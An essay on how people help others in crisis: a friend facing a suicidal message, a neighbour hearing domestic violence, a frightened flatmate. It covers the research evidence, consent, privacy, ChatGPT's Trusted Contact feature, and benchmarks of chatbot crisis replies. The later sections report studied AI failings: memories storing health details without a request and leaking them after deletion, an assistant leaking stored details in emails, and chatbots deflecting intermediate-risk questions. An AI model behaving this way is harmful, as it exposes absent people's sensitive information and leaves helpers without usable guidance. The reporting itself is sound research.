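The risk was higher in an earlier study of Copenhagen assaults known to police, in which just over one in ten peacemakers were attacked. The footage had no sound, so it also left out spoken threats.

Whether stepping in helps the victim is a separate question. In *What Difference Do Bystanders Make?*, Hamby, Weber and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,703 people aged 11 to 70 in the rural southeastern United States. Those who had suffered violence in front of witnesses said what effect the witnesses had.

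| Type of violence | Helped | Made it worse | Did both | No effect | Witness hurt or threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault by an unrelated young person | 55% | 7% | 12% | 26% | 9% |
| Physical assault by an adult | 33% | 8% | 18% | 41% | 14% |
| Sexual assault | 27% | 9% | 14% | 50% | 18% |

Witnesses helped more often than they harmed, but they made things at least partly worse in about a quarter of assaults by adults. The sexual assault figures come from fewer than 50 people, and many participants were remembering their childhoods.

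Victims of assaults by unrelated young people also reported injuries more often when a witness was present (30%) than when none was (21%). A worse fight makes more noise and draws more people, so this difference doesn't mean that witnesses cause injuries.

### When the attacker is a partner

People who help a victim of domestic abuse may remain in danger afterwards, because the abusive partner may know where they live and work. *The impact on informal supporters of domestic violence survivors* (Gregory, Williamson and Feder, 2016) reviewed 24 articles that touched on what happens to the friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues of abused women. More than half described violence, threats or harassment against these people. In one case, a woman fled to the home of her friend and neighbour before her partner killed her. The neighbour was so afraid he would come back that she moved out within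 two weeks. None of the studies was designed to measure these risks, so we can't tell from them how common the risks are.

Some helpers die. *Disparities in potential years of life lost due to intimate partner violence* reports 7,916 deaths linked to partner violence in 16 American states between 2006 and 2015. In 1,634 of them, about one in five, the person who died was not one of the partners. Valente (2022) gave a similar proportion in testimony to the US Senate and listed people who had intervened among the dead, along with children, relatives, police officers and others. The figure of 1,634 therefore doesn't show how many people died because they stepped in.

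Intervening can also make life more dangerous for the victim. Kuskoff, Mols and Parsell interviewed victims and people who work with them for *Examining Risk and Victim Agency in Bystander Interventions in Intimate Partner Violence* (2026). Active interventions often made victims feel at greater risk, and sometimes pushed them into steps they weren't ready to take. The victims then had to manage the extra danger themselves. Interviews can't establish how often this happens, but these are a good reason not to assume that any intervention is better than none.

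### The five Ds and the noise through the wall

Bystander courses often teach five ways to respond, known as the five Ds. These became popular as responses to harassment in public, so they need some adjustment for violence in a private home.

| | What it means | For the man in the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Distract | Interrupt without mentioning the violence | Ringing the bell about a parcel might stop the blows, but puts him at the door |
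| Delegate | Get help from someone better placed | Phone the emergency number |
| Document | Record what happens, for the victim to use | Write down times and what he hears, from inside his flat |
| Delay | Check on the victim afterwards | Speak to her another day, when she is alone |
| Direct | Tell the attacker to stop | Don't do this |

Researchers have tested courses that teach tactics like these, but a trial of a whole course can't show which tactic worked. Nobody seems to have compared the five with one another. The street footage suggests that direct intervention is fairly safe in public. For delay, Gregory and colleagues cite research linking support from friends and relatives to better health and less abuse later, although women with supportive friends may differ from other women in many other ways. Documenting has the least evidence, and a recording could endanger the victim if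 the man in the flat posted it online.

If the man knocks and tells his neighbour to stop, the neighbour may assume that his own partner complained. The man then goes home, and she is left with someone who is now angrier. A note or text message carries the same risk, because the neighbour may read it.

There is still a case for ringing the bell. It could interrupt the blows within seconds, when the police might take 20 minutes. But a model can't tell whether the attacker is armed or what he will do once the visitor has gone, and the low injury rate on city streets may not apply to one man alone on a landing. It could write:

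> Call the emergency number now and stay in your flat. Say you can hear shouting and blows next door, and give the flat number and floor. Ask them not to tell your neighbours who called. Don't knock or leave a note. If it goes quiet before they arrive, ring back and tell them, but don't cancel.

If he says he is going to knock anyway, the model can still reduce the danger by advising him to make the call first, take another neighbour with him, stand well back from the door and mention only the parcel.

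A few days later, if he meets the woman alone on the stairs, he could say, "I heard shouting the other night. Are you OK? You can knock on my door any time." He shouldn't press her to leave her partner or hand her a leaflet she would have to hide. She knows far more than he does about what would set her partner off.

### Talking to the flatmate

The student's flatmate isn't attacking anyone, but he is frightened and could misread an ordinary gesture. The advice for talking to someone with paranoid beliefs is to stay calm, ask very little of them, and give them time and space. Like most advice on suicide, it is based mainly on clinical experience and expert agreement.

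The student should turn off the television, speak quietly in short sentences, and sit down a little to one side, where neither of them is blocking the other's way to the door. He shouldn't touch his flatmate without asking, laugh, or whisper to someone else in the hall. He could start with:

> "That sounds really frightening. I haven't seen anyone put anything in your food, but I can see how scared you are. Do you want me to stay, or would you like some time on your own?"

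The student shouldn't go as far as agreeing about the poison. That might calm his flatmate for a few minutes, but it could strengthen the belief and make the neighbours seem more dangerous. Arguing with his flatmate, or pressing him to eat a meal the student has cooked, could make him afraid of the student too. A sealed packet of food or a glass the flatmate fills himself leaves him in control.

The student's phone is also a problem, because a flatmate who thinks people are plotting against him may be alarmed to see the student typing and glancing up at him. The model should keep its reply short enough to take in with one reading, and suggest that the student put the phone away before going in.

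If the conversation stays calm, the student should then offer to go with his flatmate to a doctor, perhaps for the lack of sleep or the stomach ache, since the flatmate may accept help with those before he accepts that his belief is wrong. Most people with psychosis are not violent, but the student should leave and call the emergency services if his flatmate picks up a weapon, sets off to confront the neighbours, or starts saying the student is part of the plot and threatens him. The student should also get medical help the same day if his flatmate has stopped drinking, has a fever, or doesn't know where he is.

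### Exhaustion and guilt

Helpers can also suffer psychologically. *The co-production of an intervention facilitating informal caregivers to support adults* (Frances, 2024) summarises research in which people caring for a suicidal adult had high levels of burnout and psychiatric problems. Many had provided intensive support after a suicide attempt without any training or support for themselves. They also said that some mental health staff shut them out or even blamed them.

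Frances, who has cared for a suicidal adult, helped develop a two-day course for such carers in Devon, England. Carers said they understood burnout better afterwards and valued meeting others in the same position. But only 12 carers took part in the pilot, compared with 87 staff, so it provides little evidence about whether the course prevents burnout.

The friends in Gregory and colleagues' review describe how the strain builds up. One answered an abused friend's calls at three in the morning in case of an emergency, but sometimes let the phone ring at nine in the evening because she had work the next day, and then felt like "a horrible person". Others were the only ones who knew about the abuse, which left them lonely and feeling wholly responsible. Some grew so frustrated that they pulled away. Maya could end up in a similar position if Daniel survives tonight and she becomes the only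 person he calls.

How guilty someone feels after a death may have little to do with what they could have done. After one woman's partner murdered her, some of her friends felt they had failed to protect her, even though they hadn't known about the abuse. People bereaved by suicide often reread the last messages, looking for a sign they missed. They are also at higher risk of suicide themselves, so a helper may later need help too.

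### What the model can tell her

During the emergency, one sentence about the limits of Maya's responsibility is enough. "Your job is to get people to him, and you've done that" is better than "You're the only one who can save him", which might get her moving but would be cruel to remember if he died. The model also shouldn't promise that he will live if she follows the steps.

If she comes back to the chat once someone is with Daniel, the model should turn to her:

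> I'm glad the crew is with him. How are you? Is anyone with you tonight? If not, could you ring someone before you try to sleep? Tomorrow, you and his brother could agree who he calls on which nights, so it isn't always you.

If Daniel has died, the model can truthfully tell her that she was acting on one text, that she couldn't have known then what she knows now, and that she didn't cause his death. It shouldn't tell her that she did everything she could, because that may not be true, and she won't believe it if she remembers waiting an hour before she rang him. It should ask whether she is safe and who can come over, and mention support groups for people bereaved by suicide. If she wants to talk about Daniel, a list of services can wait.

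The U.S. Department of Justice recommends that communities provide "safety nets" for bystanders. A chatbot is a poor substitute because it can't sit with a helper or notice a month later that she has stopped sleeping. It can suggest that she see a doctor if, after a few weeks, she still can't sleep or keeps reliving the crisis.

### Children, and helpers who are at risk themselves

Children try to help too. Hamby and colleagues cite an American survey in which about half of the children exposed to family violence had yelled at the attacker to stop, and about a quarter had called for help. If a child writes "dad is hurting mum", the model should tell them to get away from the fight, to a neighbour's if they can, to call the emergency number, and not to stand between their parents. It should add that the violence isn't their fault and that stopping it isn't their job.

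A teenager may be hiding a friend's suicidal thoughts because she promised to. The model can help her tell an adult tonight, and should ask which adult she trusts, because "tell your parents" is dangerous advice if a parent is the problem. The user's age will often be unclear, but when the message mentions school or a bedtime, the model can write as if to a child. This does little harm if the user is an adult.

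The person threatening someone may also be a danger to the helper, as when a woman asks how to protect her sister from a man who lives with them both. She and her sister both need a way out. The model should warn her that he might read the chat if he can get into her phone, but that deleting everything could make him suspicious.

Some helpers are suicidal. If Maya writes that she can't go on if Daniel dies, the model should ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she is, Daniel's brother or a crisis counsellor should take over the calls to him while she gets help, and she shouldn't drive to his flat alone.

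### Legal risk

Fear of legal trouble stops some people from helping, though the fear usually has little basis. Every American state has some form of Good Samaritan law. These laws generally protect people from lawsuits over honest mistakes made while giving emergency help in good faith and without payment. But they usually exclude gross negligence, and some cover only medical care, so those might not protect someone who breaks down a door.

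Most English-speaking countries impose no general duty to rescue a stranger, although parents and some professionals have duties to people in their care. France and Germany make it a crime not to help in an emergency when a person could do so without serious danger to themselves. Neither country requires the man in the flat to fight his neighbour, and phoning for help will often be enough. If he asks about the law during the attack, the model should tell him to call first and reassure him that an honest report is very unlikely to get him into trouble.

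## The absent person's consent and privacy

Daniel can't object to what Maya types about him or consent to her calling anyone. If he survives tonight, he will have to live with the consequences of what she did. He may want to choose who knows that he has been suicidal, because a brother who knows may watch him anxiously for years. He trusted Maya enough to ask her never to call the police, and tomorrow he will decide whether to trust her again. He also has an interest in not being forced into anything, such as a hospital stay.

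### Consent now, in advance or presumed

Daniel would give consent now if he picked up the phone and said, "Yes, ring my brother." People give advance consent when they say beforehand what they would want, as in "If I ever go quiet, ring my brother." They can also refuse things in advance, as Daniel did with the police. Presumed consent is a guess about what someone would say if anyone could ask them. Paramedics rely on it when they treat an unconscious stranger.

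What someone says now usually matters most if they have capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. In English law, adults have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a decision. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and a foolish decision doesn't prove otherwise.

Capacity depends on the decision and the moment. The student's flatmate may be able to decide to refuse visitors but unable to weigh the risk of not drinking, because he is certain the water is poisoned. If Daniel is very drunk, he might lack capacity at midnight and have it again by morning.

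Maya can't properly assess the person's capacity over the phone, and a model certainly can't assess it from her account. But they shouldn't assume that every suicidal person lacks capacity, because then no suicidal person's refusal would count.

The danger to the woman next door comes from her partner, not her own state of mind, so the man in the flat has no reason to doubt her judgement about whom to tell. While her partner is hitting her, the man can reasonably presume that she wants it to stop, which justifies an emergency call but not ringing her mother the next day.

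### May a friend break a confidence?

Suppose Daniel answers, says he wants to die, and asks Maya not to tell anyone. The argument for telling someone anyway has five premises:

1. Daniel may die tonight.
2. Death is permanent, but a friendship can recover from a broken confidence.
3. His wish for secrecy may come from a crisis that will pass.
4. Telling someone will make him safer.
5. Nothing less intrusive would work as well.

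If all five are true, Maya should tell whoever can help, but only as much as they need to know.

The third premise has a long history in philosophy. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill opposed most interference in people's lives for their own good, but he made an exception for a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

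A suicidal man may want to fall, at least for the moment. Mental Health First Aid International believes that most suicidal people don't want to die but want their pain to stop. If that is true of Daniel, stopping him is much like pulling the man off the bridge. But it isn't true of everyone, and Maya can't be sure it is true of him.

The other premises can fail too. People often misjudge risk, so Maya might expose Daniel's private life for nothing.

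Sharing what Daniel said in confidence may also do more harm than the second premise suggests, because he may confide in nobody next time, when he might be in greater danger. It is hard to know how often this happens, because researchers can't easily count what people decide not to say.

Finally, help can be punitive if it ends with police officers in the flat or a forced hospital admission. That is a stronger objection to calling the police than to ringing Daniel's brother. The case for telling someone is strongest when Daniel trusts that person and they can get to him quickly.

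### Promising privacy but not secrecy

Under the first aid guidelines, the helper should not promise secrecy about suicide, but should involve the person in deciding who else finds out. If the helper thinks the person won't stay safe, the helper should ask permission to contact a doctor or mental health professional, preferably one the person already knows and trusts. If the person refuses to let the helper tell anyone, the helper may still have to, and should let the person know who will be told.

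Maya could put it like this:

> "I won't tell anyone who doesn't need to know, but I can't keep it secret if you might die. I'd like to ring your brother. Is he the right person, or would you rather I rang someone else?"

This lets Daniel choose who finds out, but not whether anyone does. If he rejects everyone she suggests, she should tell him whom she is going to ring and why.

People who have been suicidal helped make this rule, as one of Ross and colleagues' two panels. Their agreement is some evidence of what Daniel would want if he were thinking calmly. But the researchers recruited advocates through mental health organisations, so the panel may not represent people who avoid such organisations. A separate project for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines*, added advice on when a first aider may need to break a confidence.

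headspace's *MHFA Guides*, from an Australian youth mental health organisation, advise telling adolescents that anything affecting their safety may have to go further. A friend who says this early never has to break a promise. With a teenager who refuses help, the guidelines are firmer and tell the helper to make sure that someone close to them knows.

All this advice assumes that Maya and Daniel are talking. If Daniel doesn't answer, Maya should get help first and explain when she reaches him. She doesn't have to text him that an ambulance is coming, because the text might make him leave, but she shouldn't lie if he rings back and asks.

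### Daniel and the police

Daniel's request that Maya never call the police rules out much less than she may fear. She can still call him, his brother, a crisis line and an ambulance without going against what he said.

It is harder to know whether he meant his request to cover a night like this. He may have been thinking of a noisy argument, or he may have been through a frightening welfare check and wanted to avoid another. It helps if Maya knows why he asked, because an offhand remark after a film should count for less than a careful request from a man whom officers once injured. Either way, his request is the best evidence she has of what he wants, and she shouldn't ignore it just because calling the police would be simpler.

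His wish to avoid the police still isn't absolute. If he may be dying behind a locked door and only the police can open it, she should let them, because he was probably assuming he would survive when he decided he didn't want them involved.

If she tells the model about the request, it could reply:

> You can still get him help. Ring his brother and call an ambulance. Tell the call handler that Daniel has asked not to have the police involved, and ask who they're sending. They may send officers anyway if nobody else can get in. If they do, don't try to stop them. You can explain it to him later.

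Ringing Daniel's brother may protect Daniel while respecting his wish. His brother can knock on the door without a uniform, and Daniel may let him in. But Maya should choose someone Daniel trusts, not just any relative. If the brothers haven't spoken for years, a neighbour with a spare key may be better. If she knows that a relative or partner has hurt him, she should leave that person out.

She can also limit what she tells the brother. He needs to know about the text and the silence, but he may not know that Daniel lost his job, and he doesn't need to hear it from Maya to go round. Once Daniel is safe, she can ask him whom he would want her to ring another time, and whether he would ever accept the police, so that she has his consent in advance and doesn't have to guess.

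### How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI turned advance consent into a product in May 2026, when it launched Trusted Contact, which works like this:

1. The user nominates one adult.
2. That person has a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious risk of suicide.
4. When they flag one, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
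5. Trained staff review the chat, with a target of under an hour.
6. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, staff never review a conversation for this purpose without the warning. The user therefore consents beforehand and knows when the agreement may take effect. The contact also consents, but only after OpenAI has received their name and email address.

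The user can remove the contact at any time. This protects someone whose friendship has ended, but it also lets someone in crisis remove a contact who might have helped. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing the contact after the warning stops a notice that staff are already considering.

If Daniel had nominated Maya, the sample notice would tell her that he recently discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It would ask her to reach out to him, and it would also tell her that she isn't responsible for keeping him safe. To protect his privacy, it would leave out everything he wrote.

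She wouldn't know whether "recently" meant ten minutes or several hours ago, whether he had a plan, whether he had already hurt himself, or where he was. OpenAI also warns that the notice may not reflect how the person feels now. If she then asked a chatbot what to do, she could tell it less than she can with Daniel's text about the dog.

OpenAI could let users decide in advance what else to share. Daniel might want a notice to include "My brother has a key" or "Please don't send the police". Such details would help Maya without showing her his chats.

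### Criticism and missing numbers

Few people may know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes a reporter's search for it four months after the launch. ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to her, her editor or several other users, and didn't mention it to a colleague who had just signed up. When the colleague asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. The company told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available by voice.

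Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally ChatGPT would offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People with experience of suicidal thoughts similarly said in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to nominate someone if they believe they are a burden to everyone they know. NDTV said some users may see the alerts as a breach of privacy. Those users might hide their thoughts from ChatGPT too.

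OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of the feature, but gave no numbers. Without figures on false alarms and missed emergencies, outsiders can't tell how well the feature works. NPR estimates that over a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If all of them had a contact and the system wrongly sent a notice about one in a thousand, it would frighten over 1,000 contacts a week.

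The closest test concerns the alerts that ChatGPT can send to parents, and it suggests the opposite problem. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports on an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, whose findings OpenAI disputes. The miss rate depends on how many of the 450 prompts should have triggered an alert. Trusted Contact covers adults and may perform differently.

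### What happens to Daniel's details

Maya has to tell the model something about Daniel, but much less than she will tell a call handler.

| Detail | The model | The call handler | Daniel's brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and address | Not needed, only the country | Needed | Already knows |
| Wording and time of the text | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Lost job | Useful | Useful | Can wait |
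| Past suicide attempt | Useful, without the story behind it | Needed | Only if it changes what he does |
| Request about the police | Needed | Needed | Useful if he might call them |

The model can say "your friend" throughout and shouldn't ask for Daniel's surname. It also shouldn't make the user remove a phone number from a screenshot before it helps, because Daniel's safety tonight matters more than keeping that number private.

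Privacy researchers call this an interdependent problem, because what happens to Daniel's information depends on Maya. She may not think about it, and he has no way to opt out. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on 97 invented situations in which one person's information also exposed other people. Six models each recognised, over 90% of the time, that the information belonged to more than one person. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

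The correct answer in every situation was that sharing was inappropriate, so a model that always objected would have got full marks on that question. Maya needs a model that can also recognise when sharing is right, such as when she reads Daniel's text to a paramedic.

There is little research on people in Daniel's position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and classified the people involved in the risks those studies described. Only 8 of the 123 entries were for people who appeared only in information that a user's assistant could see. The review also describes assistants that treated another person's words as the user's own. If Maya's assistant did this with Daniel's text, her account could record that she was the one saying goodbye.

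### What memory features keep

Many chatbots now have a memory that carries details from one conversation into later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request. It had stored health information about 35% of the users, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

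Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) gave details of invented people to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then questioned each assistant to see what it had kept. The memories that users could see contained about 20% fewer details than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything removed most of the information, but all five assistants still revealed some, and the leaks included details about health and self-harm.

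Pasted text containing words like "remember" could also make an assistant store more. The amount stored rose by 25% for Copilot, 15% for Claude and 10% for Gemini. A goodbye message might well contain that word. Both studies looked at what assistants keep about their users, so assistants may keep more or less about a user's friend.

Asking a chatbot to forget something isn't enough. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) found that ChatGPT kept a fact after a user asked it to forget. Deleting a single message may not work either, because the chatbot's replies can still reveal the information. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) found that providers can keep chats their staff have reviewed for up to three years after the user deletes them. Conversations about suicide seem especially likely to be reviewed by staff.

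*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that conversations with an AI lack the legal confidentiality of a talk with a therapist, and that a court can demand them. More often, the risk will come from someone nearby. *What should AI forget?* (2026) lists friends who get into a user's account among the people who might see what an assistant remembers. For example, Daniel could borrow Maya's laptop next month and read what she told the assistant about him.

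Researchers argue that systems should protect sensitive information by default, because users can't be relied on to make the right privacy choice at the right moment. Nobody in Maya's situation should have to check their settings before asking for help with a goodbye message. Companies could stop assistants from saving details of someone else's crisis unless the user asks them to. Maya could still return to the same chat to continue.

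Once Daniel is safe, the model can suggest that Maya delete the chat and check what the model has saved to memory. If she wants to pass the advice to Daniel's brother, it can suggest copying the useful lines instead of creating a public link to the whole conversation. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) examined 100,342 conversations that had been shared through such links and indexed by search engines. About 8% exposed private data. In the longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, so after a long night of messages, the chat may contain more private details than Maya remembers typing.

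### Should a model raise the alarm itself?

If Maya had told a neighbour about the text and then done nothing, the neighbour might have felt obliged to ring someone herself. Some people would expect the same of an AI, especially if a helper stops replying or refuses to call. A life may depend on it, and the company that runs the AI may be the only other party that knows.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company already notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. Trained staff assess flagged conversations first. When users are at risk of harming themselves, ChatGPT directs them to help, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents. The wording about other people could cover the man who hears his neighbour being beaten, but the policy mainly describes users who may be planning violence themselves.

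The case against the company alerting emergency services is stronger when the user is a helper. The model has one person's account and often no address. If a typed story were enough to send the police, anyone could use a chatbot to send armed officers to an enemy's home. Maya can ring the emergency services herself and answer questions from the call handler that the company couldn't. And if people expected a chatbot to report what they said about their friends, some would stop asking it for advice.

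A company might also raise alarms mainly to protect itself from lawsuits. Kaveladze and colleagues criticise chatbots that refuse to engage with people in crisis so that their makers avoid liability. Calling the police at the first mention of suicide would also put the company's legal protection before the user's safety.

For these reasons, a model shouldn't contact services without telling the helper, based only on her account. The hardest exception is a helper who writes that an attacker is breaking in and then stops replying. If the company knows where she is, trained staff could reasonably call for help, as long as users know beforehand that this may happen.

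A model that can make calls could instead offer to connect Maya to the emergency services and let her do the talking. Letting the model write to Daniel's brother or a crisis team on its own would be riskier. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails for a user, it leaked stored details to the recipients at a rate of 31.9%, including some highly sensitive ones. If Maya wants help with a message, the model should show her the draft so she can remove anything Daniel wouldn't want his brother to know.

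## What AI companies ask of their models, and how models perform

AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat people in crisis, and most of these rules assume that the user is the one in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the companies haven't agreed on what counts as an appropriate reply, when to bring in human help, or how to check that their safeguards work. The companies work largely alone because legal worries and competition limit what they share.

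### Where the rules mention helpers

Anthropic's detection system looks for helpers as well as people at risk. But the company's protocol on suicide and self-harm mentions showing a banner with crisis lines only to users who may be suicidal or harming themselves and users engaging with fiction about those subjects. Anthropic may well show helpers the banner too, since there would be little point in detecting them otherwise.

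The banner lists services for the user's location, so Maya would see lines for her own country even if Daniel lived in another. She might also dismiss it as a mistake because she isn't the one at risk, without realising that crisis lines advise worried friends. Adding "You can also call about someone else" would help.

The protocol's guidance on what Claude should write is mostly about the user's own distress. Claude should respond to the user with empathy, refer them to trained people, and encourage them to turn to people they trust. If Claude applied this to Maya too literally, it would comfort her when she needs to know who to call.

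Anthropic also has a procedure for safety concerns that reach it in other ways, such as through a third party. If Daniel had been talking to Claude, Maya could tell Anthropic that she was worried about him. The procedure gives no response time, so a report can't replace ringing him or an ambulance.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. It asks Claude to consider harm to people outside the conversation and, when a life is at risk, to point users to emergency services or basic safety information, whatever the business using Claude has instructed. Both principles protect Daniel, but neither covers how to coach a friend who can't get through to him.

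OpenAI's Model Spec is the equivalent document for ChatGPT. Its 2025 versions instruct the model to give quick, direct safety guidance when the user or a third party is in imminent danger, while acknowledging the limits of AI help. The mental health guidance is mainly about users who are struggling themselves. ChatGPT therefore has a clear instruction to treat Daniel's danger as urgent, but much less guidance on how to answer when Maya asks what to say to him.

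Google has said that Gemini "is not a substitute for professional clinical care, therapy, or crisis support", according to Northeastern Global News. That warning is sensible for someone who might use Gemini instead of a therapist, but it doesn't cover how Gemini should answer Maya, who isn't asking for therapy.

Companies can't write separate rules for every kind of user, and a capable model may work out what a helper needs from general principles. But some rules for suicidal users, such as encouraging them to contact a friend, make no sense for Maya, who is the friend.

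### OpenAI's advice to trusted contacts

OpenAI's help page *Being someone's trusted contact* gives the most detailed advice for helpers from any of these companies. It is written for people who may receive a notice that a ChatGPT user has discussed suicide. The page draws its advice from outside experts and offers 22 sample sentences to say and three to avoid. The table compares its steps with the mental health first aid guidelines.

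| Step | OpenAI's advice | First aid guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Find a private moment and start generally, for example by asking how the person is feeling | Describe what caused the worry |
| Listen | Ask open questions and don't rush to solve the problem | Much the same |
| Ask directly | "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?" | Much the same, using the word "suicide" or "killing yourself" |
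| Judge the urgency | Ask whether they might act today or soon, and what would help them feel safe | Also ask about a plan, steps taken, alcohol or drugs, and past attempts |
| Avoid guilt | Don't tell them how much their death would hurt people, judge them or play down their feelings | Much the same |
| Connect to support | Offer to contact a helpline, a professional or another trusted person together | Much the same, and call a crisis line yourself if they refuse |
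| Act on danger | Call the emergency services if they have a plan, can't stay safe or may be in immediate danger, or if you feel unsafe | Don't leave them alone, and get help even if they object |
| Agree the next contact | Set a time to talk again | Make a safety plan for a short, manageable period |

The two mostly agree, and a model that followed OpenAI's page would give Maya decent advice. The general opening suits a trusted contact, who has only a vague notice, but Maya has Daniel's text and can tell him exactly what frightened her.

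OpenAI tells contacts to ask about suicide if they are worried about it, but it could tell all of them to ask, because anyone who has received a notice already knows that the person may have discussed suicide. The first sample question, about "hurting yourself", is also less clear than the one about ending your life, because someone who wants to die may not think of that as hurting themselves.

A more serious gap is that OpenAI tells contacts to call the emergency services if the person has a plan, but gives them no sample question for finding out. It also gives them none for finding out whether the person has already done something to harm themselves, which Maya would need to know first. The page doesn't tell contacts to stay with a suicidal person or to refuse to promise secrecy, though the expert panels endorsed both rules.

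The last of OpenAI's steps covers Maya's immediate problem, that Daniel isn't answering. OpenAI suggests trying another way to reach the person, considering who else could check on them, and calling the emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. The order is good, but a contact still has to decide whether silence means danger and how long to wait.

This advice is written for people to read, and only a test would show whether ChatGPT gives a helper the same advice in a chat.

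### The tests closest to a helper's question

RAND, an American research organisation, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compared their responses with experts' ratings of how risky each question was. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* reports that the chatbots were in line with the experts on questions of very low and very high risk. On questions of intermediate risk, their responses varied a great deal between questions and between chatbots.

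Many helpers' questions probably fall in between. "How can I tell if he's about to do it?" is about an imminent suicide, but the person asking may be trying to prevent it. When the chatbots declined to answer directly, they often suggested talking to a friend or a professional, or calling a hotline. The suggestion to talk to a friend is little help when the person asking is the friend. ChatGPT also repeatedly gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, although OpenAI may have corrected this since.

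An August 2026 study by Fonseca and colleagues came closer to testing how models talk to helpers. It simulated seven relatives of people with dementia, each with a different personality, and had each relative talk to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2. The models wrote between 1.8 and 3.3 words for every word from a relative. Their average turn ranged from about 280 words for DeepSeek to almost 590 for Mistral, which is a lot for someone in shock to take in.

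An AI judge rated the models' crisis-intervention skills out of 36. Claude scored 31.1, DeepSeek 28.3, GPT-4.1 22.9 and Mistral 19.6. But the differences in how the relatives seemed to feel afterwards were too small to show that any model did better than another. The judge's estimates of stress fell least with Claude, which had the highest skills score. This may be chance, because there were only seven simulated people, but it is a reason not to assume that the most skilful-looking advice works best.

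The study covers family caregivers only in part. It tested how well models support relatives who wanted help with their own shock, whereas Maya needs advice on reaching Daniel. The researchers didn't score what happened to the person with dementia.

No published test seems to directly examine how well models coach someone who is about to help another person in a crisis. Most of the remaining evidence comes from tests in which the user is the person in distress. This evidence is indirect because a model could respond well to a suicidal user but give a helper poor advice, or the reverse.

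### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. For each conversation, they also settled on about ten criteria for a good reply, such as naming the 988 line, and weighted each from 1 to 20. Three AI judges voted on whether the model's last reply met each criterion. A reply that meets criteria weighted 18 and 12 but misses one weighted 10 scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

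The best of the 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had edited scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% on avoiding moralising, but only 46.0% on giving people practical steps to reduce their distress.

In 35.3% of the conversations where the models met every criterion for recognising a crisis, they missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research for TIME that seems to be the same study, and wrote that chatbots spotted distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

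That summary makes the result sound worse than it is. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in which a model missed a criterion, and in 94.5% of them the model still pointed the user to some human help. In the other 5.5% it offered none, which works out at about 2% of all the conversations where a model had recognised the crisis. More often, the model gave general advice where the clinicians wanted a particular service or safety step. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had mentioned help earlier but left it out of the last reply.

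General advice may be a bigger problem for a helper than for the person in crisis. A suicidal user who reads "please reach out to someone you trust" can at least think of someone. Maya already knows that Daniel needs help, but she doesn't know what order to try things in.

The models also did about the same as the danger increased, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was already doing so. One might hope they would respond more sharply in the second case, as a dispatcher would.

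In a follow-up experiment, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own replies beside clinicians' replies that met a criterion the models had missed. In 85% of the misses, measured by weight, the model identified the reply that met the criterion but didn't prefer it. The misses therefore usually came from a different standard for a good reply, or at least a preference for the model's own style, rather than a lack of knowledge. The models preferred the better reply more often when another model had written it (34.0%) than when a clinician had (10.4%). A company that wants its model to recommend calling an ambulance before it offers sympathy may have to train it to do so, because more knowledge alone may not change the reply.

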